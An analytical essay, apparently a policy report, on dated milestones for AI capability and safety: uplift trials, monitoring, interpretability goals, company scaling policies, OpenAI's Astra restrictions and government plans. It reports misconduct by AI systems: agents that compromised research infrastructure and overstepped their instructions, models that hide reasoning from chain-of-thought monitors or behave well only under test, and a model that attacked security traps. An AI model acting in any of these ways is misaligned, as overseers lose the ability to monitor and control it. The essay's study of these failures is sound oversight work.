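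METR started a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. This time, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR did not trust these results either, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most and underestimated the speed-up.

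So the 2025 result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers. It is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, though it is unclear whether those impressions have become more accurate since.

METR has now tried a design that avoids the refusals. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant AI, randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each spent eight hours on the same task, making a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. It is also a pilot with one task that has an easily measured goal, and AI may help less with research questions without such a goal.

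Even a precise figure for individual productivity would not show how much faster AI progress becomes, because faster workers still have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the fourfold one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and its author guesses that making each worker about five times faster would be enough. If the lower figure is right and the fourfold gain was real, Anthropic's staff had already achieved most of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of AI progress. METR's November assessment avoided converting productivity into pace by estimating the pace of Anthropic's progress directly, but this required the company's internal data.

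Independent testers could repeat the fixed-task experiment with each new public model to see whether the gains were growing. They could not test models that companies keep internal, which would matter most for an early warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have. These evaluators could check the 26% figure, and perhaps run trials like METR's on models the public does not yet know about.

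## Setting milestones for safety research

Early warning of a dangerous capability helps only if safeguards are ready in time, so planners need dates for safety research as well. These dates are harder to set than those for capability research because safety research often aims to prevent something from happening.

### Showing that something will not happen

One success is enough to show that an AI system has reached a simple capability milestone, such as finishing a month-long software project. A developer can't show in the same way that a model won't sabotage its users' code. A thousand clean runs make that claim more plausible but don't prove it, and a single run with sabotage disproves it.

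If a model sabotages its work in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no sabotage in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than one in a million runs, a tester therefore needs about three million runs with no sabotage. The runs must also resemble real use, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could otherwise pass them all.

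The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to calculate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to base these estimates on the structure that the model acquires during training. A sensible early milestone would be for the estimates to match the rates of common failures, which testers can count, before anyone relies on them for rare ones.

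Safety methods can also stop working. A new model can usually do what its predecessor could, but a method that caught the predecessor's lies may miss the new model's. OpenAI checks its models' behaviour mainly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before acting. It tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen this increased ability to work without written reasoning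 in Claude Mythos 5.2.

A monitor that caught 95% of sabotage attempts last year might catch far fewer by this year's models, even if nobody has changed the monitor. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub, a researcher at Anthropic, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. A safety milestone needs to specify which models it covers and when someone has to repeat the test.

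### Activity and assurance

Milestones of *activity*, such as starting a team, running a test or publishing a method, are much easier to set than milestones of *assurance*, which require someone to show that they can detect or prevent a particular failure. Here are some invented examples of each.

| Failure | Activity milestone | Assurance milestone |
|---|---|---|
| A model hides a harmful goal | Audit every new model before release | Auditors pick out at least 27 of 30 models with a planted goal, and wrongly accuse at most 3 of 30 clean ones |
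| Thieves copy a model | Hire a team to test security | A skilled team with $1 million and three months fails to copy it |
| A model helps someone make a weapon | Pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks | Fifty experienced attackers fail to get a usable answer in a month |

Activity milestones help with managing work, and researchers usually have to build a method before anyone can test it. But a company could reach every milestone in the middle column without making its models any safer.

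The assurance milestones have limits too. Even if the auditors found all 30 planted goals, their true miss rate could be nearly 10%. Planted goals may also be easier to find than those that arise on their own in training. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a small exercise of this kind at the company. One team gave a model a deliberate flaw, and several other teams worked out what was wrong with it.

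### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

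OpenAI said that to succeed, the team would have to produce "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". This is an assurance milestone, but a vague one, because OpenAI did not say how many people had to be convinced or who would ask them. It also published no dates for the intermediate steps.

OpenAI made a more specific promise about resources: it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over the four years. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's total computing power grew. If that total rose tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of it.

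In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), and joined Anthropic. Outsiders had no way to check whether the team had received the promised computing power until about half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never had.

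The July 2027 deadline has not passed, but Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI also plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and wants it to work on alignment. An automated alignment researcher was only the first stage of the 2023 plan, so OpenAI now aims to build something similar eight months after it had meant to finish the whole project. If OpenAI had published a date for the first stage, this delay would have been clear much earlier.

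### Interpretability by 2027

*Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internals. In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately bet that within 5 to 10 years, interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models, like an MRI scan. He worried that this would be too late, because AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

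The 2027 goal concerns assurance, but it is hard to judge whether "most" problems have been found when nobody knows how many a model has. Two teams could examine the model separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 20 problems, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the problems the first team found, so it probably finds about half of all problems, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25. But if there are problems that neither team's tools can detect, the true total is higher, and those problems may matter most.

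Researchers were far from a complete explanation when Amodei wrote. Anthropic had found over 30 million *features* (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain models' mechanisms completely to concentrating on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found complete explanations difficult to produce, and had made better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is still well short of the goal of reliably detecting most problems, which has a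 deadline at most 13 months away.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions they can test, as Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The fact that two leading teams gave up the same aim is decent evidence that it was harder than they had hoped. Urgency also played a part, at least at Anthropic. Lindsey writes that the company increasingly needs interpretability to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by its models, and to make up for less informative chains of thought.

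Anthropic may still be pursuing Amodei's goal despite the change, since a tool could detect most problems without explaining everything else about a model. Someone whose milestone was "explain 90% of a model's features" would now have to drop it. The test with 30 planted goals would still work, because it does not depend on how the auditors find them.

### Anthropic's safety roadmap

Anthropic has since tried more systematically to set dated safety goals. In February 2026 it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap alongside version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table combines the current goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with the older ones in its *Previous goals*. It leaves out two policy papers, due in December 2026 and January 2027, that Anthropic added in October.

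| Goal | Target date | Progress by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Produce first results from those projects | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | May date moved to September; mostly achieved |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Achieved by 8 July, in Anthropic's view |
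| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its "constitution" | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

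Anthropic's scaling policy requires it to publish a roadmap, but the roadmap's goals are not binding. Anthropic describes them as subject to change, and promises only to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal because the company can't achieve it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the roadmap contains public goals rather than commitments, and that the policy has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

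Anthropic keeps the original wording of its old goals online, with the dates and reasons for each change. Anyone can see, for example, that it postponed the May deadline ten days before it was due to put more effort into general security. OpenAI's research intern goal was harder to judge because its description had changed.

Most of the goals that Anthropic has completed were activities, such as writing a report or starting a project. The jailbreak goal came closest to assurance. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways past its *classifiers*, separate AI systems that block dangerous answers about biological weapons. It wanted an internal method that would do at least as well as all the outsiders combined, and it said in February how it would compare the two. By October it had tested an automated system on eight questions against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the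 best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

This is a real achievement, and it came nearly three months early. It shows that Anthropic has become better at finding holes in its safeguards, but many may remain. Anthropic also judged the result itself, and comparing the best attempts does not show which side found more distinct weaknesses.

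The constitution goal was harder to judge. Anthropic has published a document describing the character and principles it wants Claude to have, and part of the goal was to check a sample of training data for conflicts with it. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run also found nothing. The data may have had no serious conflicts, or the check may have failed to detect them. Anthropic could have found out which by adding known conflicts to the sample and counting how many the check caught.

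Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments for Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline, while it considered which alignment goals would be most useful. Alignment was then the only one of the roadmap's four areas (security, safeguards, alignment and policy) without a target date.

### Putting safety and capability on one time line

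Safety work can be ordered by what models can do. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, divides the necessary safety work into three chapters based on the abilities of the strongest models, beginning with preparation. In its roadmap, which takes a similar approach, Anthropic says it is plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. But the target date for its broadest security goal is July 2027, possibly several months after AI reaches that capability.

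Dates alone can hide how far safety work lags behind capabilities. Suppose researchers need eight months to show that a monitor works on a new model. If time horizons double every four months, the best models' horizons will be four times as long by the time the researchers finish. If they double every two months, they will be 16 times as long. A shared timeline should therefore show the most capable model on which each method has passed its test.

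OpenAI's declaration about its research intern shows why safety milestones would help. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". It gave March 2028 as the date for its automated researcher but no date for any safety result that should come first, so readers had no way to tell whether safety had fallen behind.

In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its defences. In August it restricted work on Astra because the model might be capable of cyberattacks. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A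 rule that holds back only the model whose safeguards are late may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

With a shared timeline, OpenAI could require its monitors to catch at least 27 of 30 planted sabotage attempts by a model before that model does research without close supervision. If the model were ready to do that research before the monitors met this requirement, everyone could see that safety work was behind schedule.

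Some safety work cannot be done until the capability it is meant to control exists. Pachocki points out that advances in safety have usually depended on advances in AI itself, and nobody could monitor chains of thought until models wrote them. But developers decide when to give a new model more freedom, so they can finish the safety work first.

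## Company commitments tied to capability thresholds

OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 because its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for models with certain dangerous abilities. This kind of rule is an *if-then commitment*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) as a commitment to have particular safeguards in place if an AI model has a particular capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

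People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on a commitment tied to a capability threshold. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect the company to do little more than run tests.

### From a capability to a safeguard

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer could offer it only in ways that stop a determined person from getting this advice, and would have to store the model's parameters where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both should not even keep the model, so in practice it would have to pause development as its models approached the threshold.

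The developer also needs a test for the capability. The ideal test would give novices the model and see whether they could make and release a real weapon, but nobody will run that test. Testers could instead have novices make a harmless substitute that is about as difficult to produce, but this is slow and expensive. Most testers use tests that are much easier to run, such as questions about biology.

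An easy test can show that a model is below the threshold, but not that the model has passed it. A model that fails basic biology questions could hardly replace an expert adviser, but answering them correctly doesn't show that it could, because plenty of people who know the answers couldn't make a weapon. Once models start to pass the test, the developer must either use a harder one or assume that a model may have reached the threshold.

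Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory well before the capability arrives. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the buffer at a factor of six. The company dropped this figure a year later because it thought the science of testing was too immature for anyone to know how big the buffer should be.

### Three policies on one risk

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published an if-then policy that covered help with chemical and biological weapons. The table compares those policies, as the Carnegie Endowment primer describes them, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

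| Policy | Threshold | Required or planned safeguards | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Model substantially raises the risk of a deliberate catastrophe | Strong protection against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers | Pause release and development as needed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Keep or improve existing filters, access controls, attack testing and security | No commitment to pause |
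| OpenAI, 2024 | "High" and "critical" levels of ability | No release of models still above "medium" after safeguards; protect "high" models from theft | Stop developing models still "critical" after safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A "critical capability level" | Security and release measures that the company picks case by case | Put the model on hold or add other protections |

The thresholds are similar, but the companies left themselves different amounts of discretion in applying them. OpenAI tied specific consequences to each level. Google DeepMind waited until a model reached a level to decide which safeguards it needed, although it intended to match safeguards to levels in a later version. Anthropic's current threshold depends on the word "significantly" and includes no success rate or comparison group, so two careful testers could easily disagree about whether a borderline model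 meets it.

Anthropic has since added a second threshold, for weapons more advanced than existing ones. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. This comparison is clearer but still hard to test safely.

Even a clear commitment can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for this risk. Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk upward but still rated it low.

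### What the companies have changed

Anthropic made the biggest change to its policy in February 2026. Until then, the policy was a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

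Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case that the model is safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

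Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose when it has removed information from the public version. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, can demand an outside review.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed repeatedly. In March 2025 the company had one threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The July 2026 threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

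Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". This explanation is believable and the rationale is sensible, but the change took effect a week before 15 July, the date as of which Anthropic's next risk report would assess its models, and by then the threshold was close.

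### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Doubling the pace of progress squares the improvement made in a year. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, a year would bring two ninefold improvements, or 81-fold in total. To count as doubled, the pace has to be at least twice both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

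In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and METR thought it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which stated this with less confidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

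METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold. This difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, so "about two" would have been a more informative description. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

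METR published this review on 5 November, along with its broader assessment that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. METR had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The published evidence alone would not have settled whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's team was not unanimous. Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, concluded from the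 assessment and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the statement to investors covered the company's current and expected progress.

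Anthropic was right to allow for expectations, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waits for the benchmark may act too late. In an October filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

However, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not reveal which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. Anthropic could have given METR a dated prediction to publish later, which would have protected its secrets for a while and still let people judge the forecast.

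It is also unclear what the decision requires Anthropic to do. Its policy lists measures for this threshold, but most were already goals in its safety roadmap, and none involves slowing down. The policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on future models, so this requirement may not apply yet. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

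### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI's decision had faster and more visible effects. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, including the most severe, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

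OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework also required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready.

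Some of the new operating rules were much more precise than the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that page staff when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An auditor could check this if-then commitment from logs. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

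Eleven days after the announcement, many Astra workloads were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, moving safety and alignment work first. OpenAI also applied the same strict safeguards to all its other cyber-related work. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on models below the Critical threshold, not on Astra. The attack, rather than any capability test, led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks. A threshold for cyber ability also could not have detected the agents' willingness to overstep their instructions.

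On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google Chrome. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

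That is strong evidence of the capability, but the evidence for the safeguards is more mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would have more than a one-in-three chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect misuse, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

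OpenAI also set traps to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests around an attack that had already happened, so they may not show how Astra would behave in a different situation.

OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted a large training run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement, and began releasing Astra within days of its September conclusion. In 2024, its framework banned further development of models that were still "critical" after safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning about Astra may be equivalent to that rule, since it believed that safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Either way, OpenAI itself decided both that the model was dangerous and that the safeguards were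 sufficient.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer had tests that could show a model was safely below a threshold, so how each company responded to that uncertainty matters. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, according to ai.rud.is, and Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act, which is how Karnofsky's buffer is supposed to work. Anthropic's estimate was almost exactly at its threshold, but the company told the public in August that the figure was below two.

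In such cases, a developer should treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can make a good case that the model is below it. Anthropic adopted a similar rule in October 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to show that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. Someone has to decide whether the case is good enough, and under Anthropic's current policy, its chief executive and responsible scaling officer have the final say on both the risk assessment and the response. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway.

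The people making these decisions have a lot to lose from a strict answer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's securities filing to mean that Anthropic has made AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, and that it warns it will lose to rivals without it. A threshold for automated research calls for caution about the same capability the company is telling investors it must achieve. This is a good reason for someone else to check its executives' judgement, though it doesn't mean they are dishonest.

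METR has done some of that checking, but its conclusions do not bind Anthropic, which also decides how much of the evidence METR can publish. In October, METR reviewed another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. In November, when METR had far more access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

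Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could bring forward the danger the threshold is meant to warn of. But METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second outside group with the same access could reduce that reliance without making anything else public.

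### Why the companies want flexibility

Some of the companies' reasons for not binding themselves more tightly come from experience. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams run frequent tests instead of better ones, so it switched to testing every six months. Its first policy also set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require the safeguards it triggered. A company that could never correct such mistakes would waste effort on the wrong precautions and might become reluctant to set thresholds at all.

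Anthropic also thinks fixed lists of safeguards are too rigid for future models. It prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe, whatever methods the developer uses. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument.

Anthropic's main reason for giving up its unconditional promise to pause is competition. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one may lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. In July, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

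The argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. OpenAI held back parts of its most advanced work for several weeks in August and still released Astra in September as one of the leading models. A year's delay would be riskier, and neither company has tried one. Every company can also use the argument as an excuse by pointing to the others.

According to Kahn, OpenAI's Pachocki called in September for all three companies' frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them, instead of leaving enforcement to the companies.

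## Milestones in government plans and rules

Pachocki wants governments to enforce safety thresholds, but governments also use milestones in other ways. China sets them as national targets. The European Union asks developers to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. In the United States, RAND has proposed milestones that planners could use to recognize when their assumptions are out of date.

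### China's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan set out how advanced Chinese AI should be, and how much revenue the industry should bring in, by each of three dates. In August 2025 the State Council added "AI Plus" targets for how widely people use AI.

| Deadline | Goal | Result |
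|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI in step with the world's most advanced | Debatable |
| 2020 | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) | Reached |
| 2020 | Related industries above 1 trillion yuan | Missed, by one estimate |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Probably reached |
| 2025 | Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan | Far exceeded or possibly missed, depending on the estimate |
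| 2027 | AI devices and agents more than 70% adopted | Open |
| 2030 | AI devices and agents more than 90% adopted | Open |
| 2030 | China is the world's main centre of AI innovation | Open |
| 2030 | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan | Already reached, by the official estimate |

Whether the revenue goals were met depends on which companies count as "core". For 2020, the consultancy iResearch put the core industry at about 151 billion yuan, barely above the target, while CAICT, a government research academy, put the AI industry at about 303 billion. iResearch also estimated that related industries were worth about 570 billion yuan, little more than half the goal.

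By 2025 the estimates were even further apart. China's industry ministry estimated that the core industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan that year, three times the target of 400 billion. iResearch's figure for 2024 was about 270 billion, so by its count the industry would have had to grow 48% in 2025 to reach the target. The State Council could have prevented this disagreement in 2017 by naming a statistical office to measure the industry and listing the activities to count.

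The goals for technical level are harder to judge. In 2020 Chinese companies were among the leaders in face recognition, but none had a language model to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The 2025 goal was easier to meet because it required world leadership only in "some" technologies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones. That release alone arguably met the goal. For 2030, people who count research papers could easily disagree with people who compare the best models about which country is the main centre of innovation.

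It is also unclear how much the plan contributed. After publishing it, the government picked large companies to lead particular fields, such as Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, was not one of them. The plan's list of promising research areas included swarm intelligence and combined human-machine intelligence, but did not single out the large language models that later drove the industry's growth. The revenue goals still made sense because they did not depend on any particular method.

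A more basic problem with the AI Plus targets is that it isn't clear what the 70% is a percentage of. If three-quarters of adults owned a phone with an AI assistant but only a third of companies used AI agents, officials could report either success or failure.

None of these goals is strictly a capability milestone, because none specifies a task that an AI system must be able to do. They can guide funding and officials' attention, but they can't show that a dangerous ability is close.

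### Europe's duty to estimate

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but companies that sign it must write a safety framework that sorts each risk into measurable tiers.

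The code also has an unusual requirement that companies forecast when their models will reach a higher risk tier. For each risk with tiers, the framework must include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the "highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models".

The estimates can be ranges of dates or probability distributions, and companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Companies may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. The framework must describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require.

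Suppose a company's best model is in the first tier for biological weapons. The company estimates a 20% chance of having a second-tier model within six months and a 60% chance within a year. If the second-tier safeguards take nine months to build, the company should start building them now, because there is at least a 20% chance that it will have the model before they are ready. A company that estimated only a median date, which would fall between six and twelve months away, might decide it could wait.

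This is probably the best use of dated milestones in any current rule, but companies define their own tiers, so two of them can forecast quite different events under the same label. Pooling their forecasts would first require common tiers, and the taskforce where the signatories meet would be a natural place to agree on them. At its July 2026 meeting, the taskforce discussed how information on the real-world use of models could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

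The estimates may also go out of date. A company has to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so an estimate that is almost a year old could be based on experience with far weaker models.

The public may never see companies' estimates of when they might reach higher risk tiers. Companies must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, but the version they publish can be a summary. METR (2025) drafted a template framework that includes such estimates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary from May 2026, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but no dates for reaching them. The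 closest public equivalent may be the early-2027 date for automated research in Anthropic's safety roadmap.

Some of OpenAI's tiers are well worded. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because if testers compared each model with whatever was already on the market, a series of small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any one of them counting as meaningful help.

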